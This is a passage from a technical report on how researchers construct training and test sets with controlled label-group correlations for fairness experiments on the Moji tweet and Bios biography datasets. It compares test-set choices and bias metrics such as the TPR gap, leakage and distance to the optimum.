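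On a version of Moji with equal shares of both sentiments and both dialects, the algorithm grouped tweets more by sentiment than by dialect. Its groups and those of two variants agreed with the sentiment labels for 74% to 76% of the tweets, but with the dialect labels for only 55% to 59%. Removing the directions therefore removed information about sentiment. Accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.52, close to guessing, and the TPR gap rose from 0.14 to 0.17. With the true dialect labels, the same removal step left accuracy at 0.76 and reduced the gap to 0.11. When the algorithm was given the true labels for 20% of the examples, accuracy was still only 0.57 and the gap rose to 0.29.

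The algorithm searched for a division into two equal halves, and both attributes split the tweets that way. Shao and colleagues report that it separates the two attributes much better when 80% of the tweets are happy and the dialects remain equal. But macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, fell from 0.66 to 0.49 after removal. A classifier that always gives the same answer would score 0.444.

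Guessing the group works better when the groups are easy to tell apart. On Bios, a standard clustering algorithm separated the biographies perfectly by gender when it used numerical representations from BERT, a widely used language model. But a controlled sweep on two-class data usually keeps both attributes at 50%, and guessing failed on Moji under that condition, so the sweep needs a group label for each example.

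### Why most studies freeze the text encoder

Most of the sweep experiments turn each text into numbers with a pretrained network, called the encoder, which they leave unchanged. The encoder is DeepMoji for tweets and BERT for biographies. The classifier on top is small, with two layers of 300 units in Han and colleagues' experiments.

Freezing the encoder saves a great deal of computing, because researchers can encode every text once and reuse the result. Han and colleagues tried 40 to 60 settings for each of several methods, and retraining BERT every time would have taken far more computing. Freezing also gives every method the same input at every ratio, so the encoder can't cause differences in the scores. It also suits methods such as the one by Ravfogel and colleagues, which edits a network's output after training.

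The drawback is that these experiments don't show how a skewed training set changes the encoder itself. Elazar and Goldberg's results suggest that the skew does change it. They trained their own encoder on tweets to predict sentiment and measured the leakage of dialect from its output. Leakage was 64.5% after training on balanced data and 73.5% after training on 80/20 data, compared with 84.7% for the unchanged DeepMoji. Their encoder therefore kept less information about dialect than DeepMoji does, and the amount depended on the training ratio. Neither effect can occur when the encoder is frozen. Freezing also limits methods that are meant to make the encoder discard the group, since they can change only the layers above it.

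Scores also depend on which outputs of a frozen encoder are used. BERT produces a vector for each word or word piece, plus one for a special marker at the start of the text. Most Bios studies use only the marker's vector. In *Balancing out Bias*, averaging the vectors for the whole text instead improved accuracy by 1.4% and the TPR gap by 2.4% without any debiasing. Two papers reporting results for "frozen BERT on Bios" may therefore start from different gaps.

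## Setting the label-group correlation in the training set

Once every example has a target label and a group label, researchers sort the examples into cells, one for each combination of the two labels, and decide how many to draw from each cell. The simplest procedure handles two classes of equal size and two groups of equal size. More general procedures allow unequal sizes or dozens of classes, but they make it harder to change only the correlation.

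### One ratio with equal classes and groups

In the balanced two-by-two design, a training set of N examples has pN/2 in each of the two large cells and (1 − p)N/2 in each of the two small ones. For 100,000 tweets, this gives:

| Training ratio p | Happy AAE | Happy SAE | Sad AAE | Sad SAE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 0.2 |
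| 0.7 | 35,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 0.6 |

One way to draw the tweets is to shuffle each cell once and take as many as needed from the top of the list. The versions at 0.7 and 0.8 then have 90,000 tweets in common. If the researcher drew each version independently, the versions would share fewer tweets, and some of the difference in scores would come from which tweets were drawn. Repeating the procedure with new shuffles shows how much the choice of tweets affects the scores. In their 2016 experiments, Landeiro and Culotta averaged the accuracy over five random splits for every combination of training and test settings.

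### Fixing unequal totals

Landeiro and Culotta's procedure also works when the classes or groups differ in size. They choose a value b for P(y = 1 | z = 1), the share of the positive class within one group. They also require P(y) and P(z) to be the same in the training set as in the test set, so that only P(y | z) differs between the two. Writing c for P(y = 1) and g for P(z = 1), the cells are:

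| | z = 1 | z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | bg | c − bg |
| y = 0 | (1 − b)g | 1 − c − (1 − b)g |

The training ratio p is the share of a group within a class, while b is the share of a class within a group. The two are equal in the balanced design but can differ a lot in other designs.

An example from Landeiro and Culotta's 2018 paper shows why the totals matter. A classifier learns to recognise smokers from data in which 90% of the women and 50% of the men smoke, then has to classify new users among whom 10% of the women and 50% of the men smoke. If there are as many women as men, the overall share of smokers also falls from 70% to 30%, so a drop in accuracy could come from that fall or from the changed correlation between gender and smoking. In a controlled version, the overall share stays at 50%, so when the share of smokers among women falls from 90% to 10%, the share among men must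 rise from 10% to 90%.

With these cells, the correlation is

r = (b − c) × √(g / ((1 − g) × c(1 − c))).

When the classes are equal in size and so are the groups, the correlation is 2b − 1. For the same b, it is smaller when one group is rare. In one of their 2016 tasks, Landeiro and Culotta predicted whether a film review was positive, with the horror genre as the nuisance variable. About 18% of the films were horror films. If a sample keeps that share and half its reviews are positive, b = 0.9 gives a correlation of 0.37, compared with 0.8 for equal groups.

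### Moving between distributions with one parameter

Bios has 28 professions and two genders, which makes 56 cells. Nobody can vary all of these separately and still interpret the results. Han and colleagues therefore use a single parameter α to move from the original distribution P toward a target distribution Q:

P′(y, z) = (1 − α) P(y, z) + α Q(y, z).

At α = 0 the training data keep their original distribution, and at α = 1 they match the target. Values above 1, up to 2, go past the target and reverse the original pattern.

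Han and colleagues described two balancing targets in *Balancing out Bias*. Conditional balance makes the groups equal in size within each class and leaves the class sizes unchanged. Joint balance makes every combination of class and group equal in size, which also makes the classes equal. The 80/20 version of Moji already has equal group totals, so equalizing those alone would not remove the label-group correlation.

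Under conditional balance with two groups, if s is the original share of women in a profession, the new share is

s′ = ½ + (1 − α)(s − ½).

About 90% of the nurses in Bios are women. The share falls to 50% at α = 1 and 10% at α = 2. The same rule applies to every other profession, so the skew shrinks by the same factor in each before it reverses. On Moji, the two targets are identical because the classes are already equal, and α is just another way to write the training ratio, p = 0.8 − 0.3α.

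Joint balance is harder to interpret on Bios because it also changes the class sizes. It can also produce negative probabilities. For example, male professors make up 16.4% of the original training set, whereas a uniform distribution gives each cell 1.8%. At α = 2, the formula gives 2 × 1.8% − 16.4%, or about −12.8%. Han and colleagues correct this by setting negative values to zero and dividing the remaining values by their sum.

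The repair yields a valid distribution, but not the intended reversal. At α = 2, it would empty seven of the 56 cells in the full Bios training set, including those for both male and female professors. A classifier trained on this version would have no examples of professors, who account for 30% of the original biographies, so its errors would reveal little about gender.

With two groups, conditional balance avoids negative cells because s′ stays between s and 1 − s for α between 0 and 2. Making the professions equal in size first also prevents negative values. In their Bios experiments, Han and colleagues used 30,000 training biographies, with about 1,000 for each profession.

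### Why the class ratio needs separate control

Class imbalance means that one class is more common than another. Stereotyping, in these papers, means that a demographic group is more common in one class than in another. A training set can have either without the other, and a debiasing method that handles one may fail on the other.

Unequal classes also weaken the correlation that a given ratio produces, as in the setting where Han and colleagues made 90% of the training tweets happy. They varied p from 0.1 to 0.9 there, and three of the resulting versions are:

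| Training ratio p | Happy AAE | Happy SAE | Sad AAE | Sad SAE | All AAE | Correlation | Correlation if classes were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18% | 72% | 8% | 2% | 26% | −0.41 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 72% | 18% | 2% | 8% | 74% | 0.41 | 0.6 |

For a share c of happy tweets, the share of AAE tweets is g = cp + (1 − c)(1 − p), and the correlation is

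r = (2p − 1) × √(c(1 − c) / (g(1 − g))).

AAE's share of the data also changes with the ratio, from 26% at 0.2 to 74% at 0.8. If a method's scores differ between these versions, the cause could be the correlation, the shortage of one dialect, or the small size of the cell that contains only 2% of the data.

Fixing the dialect totals would remove one of these causes, but it would severely limit the range of correlations researchers could test. Suppose 90% of the tweets are happy and half are in each dialect. The correlation then can't exceed 1/3, which it reaches when every sad tweet is in SAE and AAE makes up 5/9 of the happy tweets. To test a wide range, researchers need fairly equal classes or must let the group totals vary.

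The correlation also changes when researchers fix the ratio and vary the class sizes. Han and colleagues did this in another setting, where they held p at 0.9 and varied the share of happy tweets from 0.1 to 0.9. The correlation is 0.8 when the classes are equal and 0.62 at either end of that range.

*Fairness-aware Class Imbalanced Learning* (Subramanian, Rahimi and colleagues, 2021) varied class imbalance and stereotyping on the same Twitter data, both together and separately. To vary them together, it used three versions of the data. The first approximates natural proportions, with 70% positive tweets and 18% AAE in each class. In the second, called 90/90, 90% of the tweets are positive, and AAE makes up 90% of the positive tweets and 10% of the negative ones. The third, 95/95, replaces these figures with 95% and 5%.

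| Version | Positive AAE | Positive SAE | Negative AAE | Negative SAE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.6% | 57.4% | 5.4% | 24.6% | 0 |
| 90/90 | 81% | 9% | 1% | 9% | 0.62 |
| 95/95 | 90.25% | 4.75% | 0.25% | 4.75% | 0.67 |

Between the first two versions, the correlation rises from 0 to 0.62, the positive class grows from 70% to 90%, and the share of tweets in AAE rises from 18% to 82%. These versions can show whether a method handles several difficulties at once, but not which difficulty caused a failure. Between 90/90 and 95/95, the correlation hardly changes, while the smallest cell shrinks to a quarter of its size. Any difference between the results on those two versions is therefore probably due more to scarce examples and unequal classes than to a stronger correlation.

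Subramanian and colleagues varied the two factors separately in further experiments. In one, they kept the classes equal and raised the ratio from 0.5 to 0.8. In the other, they kept the ratio at 0.8 and raised the share of positive tweets from 70% to 90%. Only the first varies the correlation without also changing the class balance. In the second, the correlation falls from 0.57 to 0.41, and the test data change along with the training data, so the scores at different class shares are not comparable.

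A ratio such as "80/20" therefore does not fully describe a training set. Readers can calculate the correlation and both sets of totals if a paper gives the size of every cell.

### Training size and repeated examples

A larger training set usually produces a better classifier, so a sweep should use the same number of examples at every ratio. This is easy when every combination of label and group has plenty of examples. Otherwise, researchers have to use a smaller set at every ratio, let the size vary, or repeat some examples.

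The standard Moji training set has two cells of 40,000 tweets and two of 10,000. Without repeating tweets, a training set resampled from it can grow only until one cell runs out. At a ratio of 0.5, each cell can supply only 10,000 tweets, for a total of 40,000. At 0.2, the two small cells must each supply 40% of the data, which limits the total to 25,000.

Sampling with replacement means that a tweet can be drawn again after it has been chosen. This allows a training set of any size, and it is the procedure that Han and colleagues describe. But it doesn't create new text. If a researcher draws k times from a cell of n tweets, the expected number of different tweets is about n(1 − e^(−k/n)). Applied to the standard Moji set, the formula gives:

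| Training ratio p | Largest set without repeats | Different tweets in 100,000 draws with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25,000 | 37,300 |
| 0.4 | 33,300 | 50,500 |
| 0.5 | 40,000 | 55,500 |
| 0.6 | 50,000 | 59,500 |
| 0.8 | 100,000 | 63,200 |

The training sets in the last column all have 100,000 entries, but the one at 0.2 has about 40% fewer distinct tweets than the one at 0.8. In the 0.2 set, the 40,000 happy SAE entries come from at most 10,000 tweets, so each appears about four times on average. Repeating a tweet has much the same effect as giving it more weight in training. The repeats add no new examples of how SAE speakers express happiness, and the classifier may memorise them.

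Sampling with replacement also leaves out usable tweets from the large cells. At a ratio of 0.8, the original 100,000 tweets already have the required cell sizes, but random draws omit more than a third of them. Researchers can reduce this loss by repeating tweets only in cells that are too small. At a ratio of 0.5, this would give 70,000 different tweets instead of about 55,500.

The best solution is to collect 40,000 tweets for every cell and draw without replacement. The next best is to use 25,000 tweets at every ratio. This discards three quarters of the data at 0.8, but it prevents the number of tweets from causing differences between ratios. Training an additional model on all 100,000 tweets at 0.8 would show how much the smaller training set reduces accuracy.

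On Bios, the number of biographies that can be kept depends heavily on the target distribution. Joint balance without repeats limits every cell to 88 biographies, the number of female rappers, which leaves 4,928 of about 257,000. Conditional balance with the original class sizes allows about 36,700. Dietitians set that limit because they have the most unequal gender split, with only 183 men. A full reversal at α = 2 reduces the total to about 19,800.

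Each additional two-valued protected attribute doubles the number of cells, which makes the shortage worse. Landeiro and Culotta raised this objection to balancing data by discarding examples, a method they used as a baseline.

In one of their 2016 experiments, Landeiro and Culotta changed the size of the training set along with the correlation. They trained a classifier to recognise from speeches whether a Canadian member of parliament was Liberal or Conservative, with membership of the governing party as the nuisance variable. The Liberals were the governing party in the first parliament and the Conservatives in the later one. The experiment started with training data from the first parliament and gradually added data from the later one, which was also used for testing. Populations can realistically change this way, but each addition made the training set both larger and more like the test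 data, so either could explain an improvement in accuracy.

### A worked case with clinical notes

*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) shows how these limits apply to a small dataset. The task is to detect documented drug abuse in the social history section of a clinical note. The group is the note's source, which is either the University of Washington Medical Center (UW), whose notes concern patients with chronic pain, or MIMIC, a collection of notes about intensive care patients.

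| Source | Notes | With drug abuse | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UW | 2,528 | 1,040 | 41.1% |
| MIMIC | 1,877 | 371 | 19.8% |

Ding and colleagues combined the dataset's original training, development and test notes and drew new sets of 2,000 training and 500 test notes, using no note more than once. They fixed the share of training notes with drug abuse at 50% for UW and 20% for MIMIC, a MIMIC-to-UW prevalence ratio of 0.4.

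They then varied two things. The share of MIMIC notes, which was the same in training and testing, ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.05. The prevalence ratio in the test set ranged from 0 to 10, also in steps of 0.05. The overall share of notes with drug abuse had to be the same in the training and test sets. If c is that share, m is the share of MIMIC notes and R is the test set's prevalence ratio, the shares of notes with drug abuse in the test set are

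UW: c / (1 − m + Rm), and MIMIC: R times that figure.

For example, with half the notes from each source, c is 0.35. A test ratio of 0.4 reproduces the training distribution, while a ratio of 4 reverses the correlation:

| | Training | Test, ratio 0.4 | Test, ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UW, drug abuse | 500 | 125 | 35 |
| UW, no drug abuse | 500 | 125 | 215 |
| MIMIC, drug abuse | 200 | 50 | 140 |
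| MIMIC, no drug abuse | 800 | 200 | 110 |
| Correlation of MIMIC with drug abuse | −0.31 | −0.31 | 0.44 |

The two ranges give 17 × 201 = 3,417 combinations, but Ding and colleagues could draw valid samples for only 1,287 of them. Some combinations are mathematically impossible. If 20% of the notes come from MIMIC, a test ratio of 5 would require 122% of those notes to mention drug abuse. Other combinations require more notes than are available. If 60% come from MIMIC, the training set uses 240 of the 371 MIMIC notes that mention drug abuse. The remaining 131 are enough for a test ratio of 3, but a ratio of 4 needs 137.

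Valid combinations with different mixes of sources are harder to compare because the overall share of notes with drug abuse changes with the mix. The share is the same in training and testing, but it is 41% when MIMIC supplies 30% of the notes and 32% when MIMIC supplies 60%. The grid of prevalence ratios also has 20 values below 1 and 180 above it, even though ratios of 0.1 and 10 are proportionally the same distance from 1. Ding and colleagues noted this uneven spacing and planned to correct it. Equal steps in the correlation, or in the logarithm of the ratio, would spread the tests more evenly.

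This design fixes the training distribution and varies the test distribution, whereas a correlation sweep does the opposite. Ding and colleagues listed the fixed training rates as a limitation. The same notes could support a sweep, but only a small one. A balanced test set of 500 notes would use 125 of the MIMIC notes with drug abuse and leave 246 for training. At one end of a sweep from 0.2 to 0.8, MIMIC notes with drug abuse would have to make up 40% of the training set, so each version of the training set could have at most 615 notes instead of 2,000, unless some notes were repeated.

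## Choosing the test set and holding it fixed

Researchers score the models on four kinds of test set, each suited to a different question.

| Test set | Make-up | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | All cells are equally large | How accurate is the model when the group gives no information about the label? |
| Matched | Same label-group correlation as the training set | How accurate would the model be on more data like its training data? |
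| Natural | The proportions in which the data were collected | How accurate would the model be on the population the data came from? |
| Ranged | Several test sets with different correlations | How does accuracy change if the correlation shifts after training? |

A matched test set changes whenever the training ratio does, so a difference in accuracy between two ratios could come from the model or the test set. The other three kinds of test set can stay the same for every model.

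### Opposite accuracy trends on the same tweets

Two papers show how much this choice matters. Both report results for a sentiment classifier trained without debiasing on the Twitter data at ratios of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. As the ratio increased, accuracy rose from 76% to 84% in Ravfogel and colleagues' paper but fell from 75.5% to 71.9% in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022). The TPR gap grew by 0.26 in both.

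A matched test set in the first paper and a balanced one in the second would explain the difference. This is an inference, because neither paper states the composition of its test set for this experiment, but a short calculation supports it.

Let L be the model's average accuracy in the two cells that are large in training, happy AAE and sad SAE, and S its average accuracy in the two small ones. On a test set with ratio p′, the large cells make up a share p′ of the examples, so accuracy is p′L + (1 − p′)S. On a balanced test set it is (L + S)/2. Subtracting gives

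accuracy at p′ = balanced accuracy + (p′ − 0.5) × (L − S).

L − S is the average of the two classes' TPR gaps, each calculated as the large cell's TPR minus the small cell's. The published gap can be used in place of L − S if the two classes have similar gaps. The last column of this table shows the accuracies from Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, converted with the formula from a balanced test set to a matched one.

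| Training ratio | Accuracy, Ravfogel | TPR gap, Ravfogel | Accuracy, Basu Roy Chowdhury | TPR gap, Basu Roy Chowdhury | Basu Roy Chowdhury, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 0.19 | 75.5% | 0.15 | 75.5% |
| 0.6 | 78% | 0.29 | 75.5% | 0.24 | 77.9% |
| 0.7 | 81% | 0.38 | 74.4% | 0.33 | 81.0% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 0.45 | 71.9% | 0.41 | 84.2% |

After rounding, the converted accuracies match those reported by Ravfogel and colleagues at all four ratios. The papers apparently describe nearly the same models tested on different mixtures of tweets.

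The gaps grow in both papers because each true positive rate is calculated within one cell. A cell's size affects how precisely its rate can be measured, but not the expected rate. The make-up of the test set therefore doesn't explain why Ravfogel and colleagues' gaps are 0.04 to 0.05 larger throughout. That difference must come from something else, such as how the networks were trained or how each paper combines the two classes.

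Two other comparisons also suggest that Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi used a balanced test set. At a ratio of 0.8, they report an accuracy of 71.9% and a gap of 0.41, close to the 72.5% and 0.39 reported by Han and colleagues, who state that their test set is balanced. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi also report a demographic parity difference of 0.81 at that ratio. On a balanced test set, the two dialects' shares of tweets labelled happy would differ by L − S, or 0.41, and so would their shares labelled sad, giving a sum of 0.82. On a matched test set with the same accuracy and gap, the sum would be about 1.05.

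The code is less conclusive. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi refer users of their code to the repository of Ravfogel and colleagues for data, and use the same four ratios. In that repository, the script *run_deepmoji_debiasing.sh* splits the tweets into training, development and test data, then passes the ratio to the program that loads them to train the sentiment classifier. This would allow the same ratio in all three parts, but the script doesn't show how the test tweets are selected. Ravfogel and colleagues do say that one limitation of their method is its assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution, which is consistent with a matched test set.

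If the inference is right, the 8-point rise in the first paper combines two opposite effects. On a balanced test set, the model trained at 0.8 would score 70.5%, which is 5.5 points lower than the model trained at 0.5. The change in the test set then added 13.5 points.

A classifier can score well on a matched test set even if it ignores what the tweets are about. At a ratio of 0.8, labelling every AAE tweet happy and every SAE tweet sad is right 80% of the time, a higher accuracy than either paper's classifier achieved at 0.5. On a balanced test set, the same rule is right half the time.

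### The same pattern in earlier experiments

Elazar and Goldberg had already reported higher accuracy on skewed data in 2018. They measured accuracy on the main task and leakage with a separate classifier, which they called the attacker.

| Task | Group | Accuracy, balanced | Accuracy, 80/20 | Leakage, balanced | Leakage, 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Dialect | 67.4% | 79.5% | 64.5% | 73.5% |
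| Mentions another user | Dialect | 81.2% | 86.0% | 71.5% | 73.8% |
| Mentions another user | Gender | 77.5% | 76.8% | 60.1% | 64.0% |
| Mentions another user | Age | 74.7% | 77.5% | 59.4% | 59.7% |

The 12.1-point increase for sentiment is hard to explain unless the 80/20 model was also tested on 80/20 data, because training on skewed data should not make a model better on balanced data. If the model was tested on 80/20 data and was no better on balanced data, the formula implies an average TPR gap of at least 0.121 / 0.3, or about 0.40. The two later papers found gaps of 0.45 and 0.41 at this ratio, so a matched test set is a plausible explanation here too.

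A matched test set doesn't always produce such an increase, as the results for gender show. Gender is hard to recognise from these tweets, so the best guess about it would predict the 80/20 label correctly only about 61% of the time, compared with about 70% for dialect. The gender guess therefore adds little for a model that already gets 77.5% right from the text.

### Measuring leakage on balanced data

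Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested the attacker on balanced data so that it couldn't predict dialect from sentiment. Such predictions can considerably distort the measured leakage.

Suppose the encoder's output reveals a tweet's sentiment perfectly and contains nothing about dialect. On 80/20 data, an attacker that guesses AAE for every happy tweet and SAE for every sad one is right 80% of the time. If it can recognise the sentiment only 67.4% of the time, like the classifier trained on balanced data, it still reaches

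0.674 × 0.8 + 0.326 × 0.2 = 60.4%.

Random guessing gives 50%, so a researcher would report substantial leakage where there is none. The false result would be nearly as large as the 64.5% that Elazar and Goldberg measured on balanced data. It would also grow with the training ratio, so it would look like an effect of the skewed training data on the representation.

The attacker's training data needs to be balanced as well as its test data. An attacker trained on 80/20 data would learn to predict dialect from sentiment, and on balanced test data that prediction would be right only half the time. When the sentiment pointed to the wrong dialect, it could override real signs of dialect in the representation, and the measured leakage would be too low. With balanced training data, sentiment doesn't help predict dialect, so the attacker has to learn from the signs of dialect itself.

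The increases in leakage are therefore evidence about the encoders. For gender, leakage rose by 3.9 points, but accuracy on the main task did not improve. The encoder apparently retained more information about gender even though it was of little use to the classifier.

### The cost of a natural test set

In their experiments on the Bios biographies, Han and colleagues used a test set with the same proportions as the collected biographies. Overall accuracy on such a test set estimates the share of similar biographies the model would classify correctly, which is useful to someone who wants to process biographies from the same source. It is less useful for measuring the effect of changing the training set, because a few common professions dominate the result.

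Professors make up about 30% of the biographies and rappers about 0.35%. If the model's recall for professors falls by 20 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by 6 points. The same drop for rappers lowers overall accuracy by only 0.07 points. The RMS gap instead weights all 28 professions equally.

Holding the test set fixed matters most under joint balance, which changes the class sizes along with the gender split. Han and colleagues found large drops in accuracy beyond the balanced point, α = 1, and attribute them to the unchanged test set. The professions common in the test set were rare in the training data.

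Such a drop can occur without any group bias, as the tweet model from earlier in this report shows. Suppose sentiment and dialect are uncorrelated and 30% of the training tweets are happy. The best classifier then needs stronger evidence to label a tweet happy, so it recognises 71.8% of happy tweets and 92.3% of sad ones, in both dialects. Its accuracy is 86% on test data with 30% happy tweets and 78% on test data with 70%. The TPR gap is zero in both cases.

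A fall in accuracy on Bios above α = 1 is therefore not by itself evidence that the model relies more on gender. Conditional balance removes most of the ambiguity because the class sizes stay the same. Researchers who use joint balance can weight every profession equally when they average accuracy. The mismatch in class sizes still affects individual predictions, but professors no longer dominate the average.

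Natural proportions also leave some cells too small to measure well. If the 99,000 test biographies have the same proportions as the training set, they include only about 34 female rappers. If the true positive rate were 70% for both genders, the 95% margin of error on the measured gap would be about 0.16 for rappers and 0.01 for professors. Both gaps count equally in the RMS gap, and because each gap is squared, random errors in either direction tend to increase the result.

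A fully balanced test set could include only about 34 biographies from each of the 56 cells, or roughly 1,900 of the 99,000. Averaging the true positive rates of all cells with equal weight estimates the same accuracy and uses every biography, although the rates for the rarest cells remain uncertain.

On tweets, where every cell has plenty of examples, balancing the test set makes the estimate of the gap more precise. With 8,000 test tweets and true positive rates near 75%, the margin of error for the gap in one class is about 0.027 on a balanced test set and 0.034 on a matched 80/20 one, because the matched set has only 800 tweets in each small cell instead of 2,000.

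### Testing at a range of correlations

Deployment data may have neither the training correlation nor a correlation of zero, which is a reason to use a range of test sets, as Landeiro and Culotta did. They plotted F1 against the training correlation minus the test correlation, so a robust method gives a nearly flat line and a low standard deviation.

Their results show a drawback that a balanced test set alone would not reveal. In predicting whether Twitter users smoked, with gender as the nuisance variable, their two most robust methods scored about 5 points lower than the alternatives when the training and test correlations were equal. If a correlation persists in deployment, it helps predict the label, so a classifier that ignores it loses some accuracy.

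The standard deviation can hide poor performance, because a method that performs equally badly at every correlation has a standard deviation of zero. It also depends on the range of correlations tested, since including more extreme test sets makes every model that is sensitive to the correlation look less robust.

Plotting scores only against the difference between the training and test correlations can also group together cases with different accuracy. In the tweet model, a classifier trained at a correlation of 0.8 and tested at zero is 72% accurate, while one trained at 0.4 and tested at −0.4 is 78% accurate, although the difference in correlation is 0.8 in both cases. A grid with the training correlation on one axis and the test correlation on the other keeps these cases separate.

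When the classes are equal in size and so are the groups, researchers can use the formula from the Twitter comparison to calculate accuracy at any test ratio from the results on a single balanced test set. For the model that Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi trained at 0.8, the formula gives an accuracy of 84% at a test ratio of 0.8, 72% at 0.5 and 60% at 0.2. Researchers can also calculate F1 from the true positive rates and sizes of the four cells.

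The formula also links robustness to fairness. For one trained model, the standard deviation of accuracy across test ratios equals |L − S| times the standard deviation of the ratios. If the small cells have lower true positive rates than the large ones, closing those gaps also makes accuracy more stable.

But a model can have stable accuracy and still treat the two groups unequally. If it recognises both happy and sad tweets less often in SAE than in AAE, by the same amount, the two gaps cancel in L − S. Accuracy then stays the same at every test ratio, and the disadvantage for SAE tweets shows up only in the gap for each class.

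### Does a balanced test set describe anything real?

Few populations have cells of equal size. Elazar and Goldberg themselves called perfectly balanced data an extreme case that does not represent real-world datasets. A company that knows its data will be split 80/20 could reasonably object that accuracy on a balanced test set is the wrong basis for choosing a model.

In the tweet model, the company's argument would have some merit. The classifier trained at 0.5 is 84.1% accurate on both 80/20 and balanced test data. The classifier trained at 0.8 is 88.8% accurate on the 80/20 data and 78.8% accurate on the balanced data. It is the more accurate of the two only when the test ratio exceeds about 0.66.

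A balanced test set is useful because it isolates the model's reliance on the group. If accuracy falls as the training ratio rises, while the number and variety of training examples stay the same, the model has probably learned to use dialect. On a matched test set, the same reliance can raise accuracy, so a debiasing method that removes it will look harmful.

The objection is a good reason not to present balanced accuracy as a forecast for deployment, but a weaker reason to use another test set. Anyone who has the true positive rate for each cell can estimate accuracy in their own population by weighting the rates by its cell sizes. Papers should therefore report all four rates, not just accuracy and the RMS gap. This estimate assumes that the texts within each cell resemble those in the test set, so it will be wrong if, for example, happy SAE tweets in the new population use different slang.

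Researchers should set the test examples aside before drawing the training sets. If they resample first and split afterwards, copies of one tweet can end up in both the training and test sets, most often at the ratios that require the most repeats. In a collection such as PAN16, which has hundreds of tweets from each user, they should also keep all of a user's tweets on the same side of the split. Including equal numbers of test examples for each combination of label and group does not protect against wrong labels, because a true positive rate calculated from biased test labels measures agreement with the bias.

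## Choosing metrics, a development set and a rule for picking models

At each ratio in a sweep, researchers may train one method with dozens of settings and several random seeds, and they can keep the model from any pass through the training data. They publish the scores of only one setting, usually averaged over seeds. Their choice of metrics and their rule for picking that setting can change which debiasing method looks best.

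### Scores for a single model

On the tweets, the true positive rates in the four cells determine every score except leakage. On a balanced test set, accuracy is their average, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four. The demographic parity difference is half the difference between the two signed TPR gaps. Three invented models show what each score leaves out:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
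|---|---|---|---|
| TPR, happy AAE | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| TPR, happy SAE | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| TPR, sad AAE | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| TPR, sad SAE | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| RMS gap | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Demographic parity difference | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Model A predicts happiness more often for AAE tweets, while model B is less accurate on SAE tweets, whatever their sentiment. They have the same RMS gap, and only the signed gaps or the parity difference distinguish them. Model C has no gap, but it is no more accurate than A or B for any combination of dialect and sentiment, and worst-group accuracy shows this lack of improvement.

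Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) report a real case like model C in *Fair Enough*. They tested iterative null-space projection (INLP), Ravfogel and colleagues' method, which repeatedly removes the directions in a representation that reveal the group. When they picked the setting with the highest fairness on the Bios biographies, the model had no measurable gap and an accuracy of 29.8%. A model that labelled everyone a professor would score almost the same, because professors make up about 30% of the data. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) warns that selecting on fairness alone can lead to such trivial models.

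### How an average hides one bad class

With 28 professions, a single number for the gap can hide a serious failure. For example, one model could have a gap of 0.05 in 27 professions and 0.60 in the last, while another has a gap of 0.125 in all of them.

| | One bad profession | Equal gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0.070 | 0.125 |
| RMS gap | 0.124 | 0.125 |
| Largest gap | 0.60 | 0.125 |

The first model looks much fairer by the mean gap. The RMS gap gives more weight to large gaps, but it is still the same for both models. Papers should therefore also report the largest gap, its margin of error and the profession where it occurs, since the rarest professions have the noisiest gaps.

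*Fair Enough* also compares two versions of a model trained without debiasing, saved after the fifth and ninth passes through the data. For paralegals, the earlier version had smaller differences between groups but a lower true positive rate for every group. No average can determine which version is better. Han and colleagues recommend publishing a confusion matrix for each group, which counts how often the model gave each label to the members of each class. This takes 8 numbers for the tweets and 1,568 for Bios with two genders, and other researchers can calculate almost any fairness score from them.

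### Why low leakage and a small gap are different results

A model can have high leakage and no TPR gap. In the tweet model from earlier in this report, the classifier trained at a ratio of 0.5 receives the dialect as an input, so leakage is 100%. The gap is still zero because dialect does not help the classifier predict the label.

A model can also have a gap when its predictions contain no information about dialect. Model B labels half of the tweets in each dialect happy, but its gap is 0.20. If a representation contains no information about the group, any classifier that uses only that representation satisfies demographic parity but does not necessarily satisfy equal opportunity.

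Han and colleagues measured both in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* on tweets with an 80/20 split. Adversarial training, one of the methods they tested, trains the model to prevent a second network from recognising the group. The RMS gaps below combine their published gaps for the two classes.

| | Leakage from the last hidden layer | Leakage from the output | RMS gap |
|---|---|---|---|
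| Unmitigated | 85.6% | 70.1% | 0.41 |
| INLP | 66.6% | 66.2% | 0.34 |
| Adversarial training | 84.3% | 61.5% | 0.22 |

INLP removed much more information about dialect from the hidden layer, but adversarial training had the smaller gap. *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared a wider range of methods on tweets and biographies and found no correlation between representational and empirical fairness. A sweep that measures only leakage therefore can't show whether a method equalises errors.

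### Distance to the optimum

Distance to the optimum (DTO) combines accuracy and fairness in one number. Fairness here is 100 × (1 − RMS gap), and the optimum is 100 on both scales:

DTO = √((100 − accuracy)² + (100 − fairness)²).

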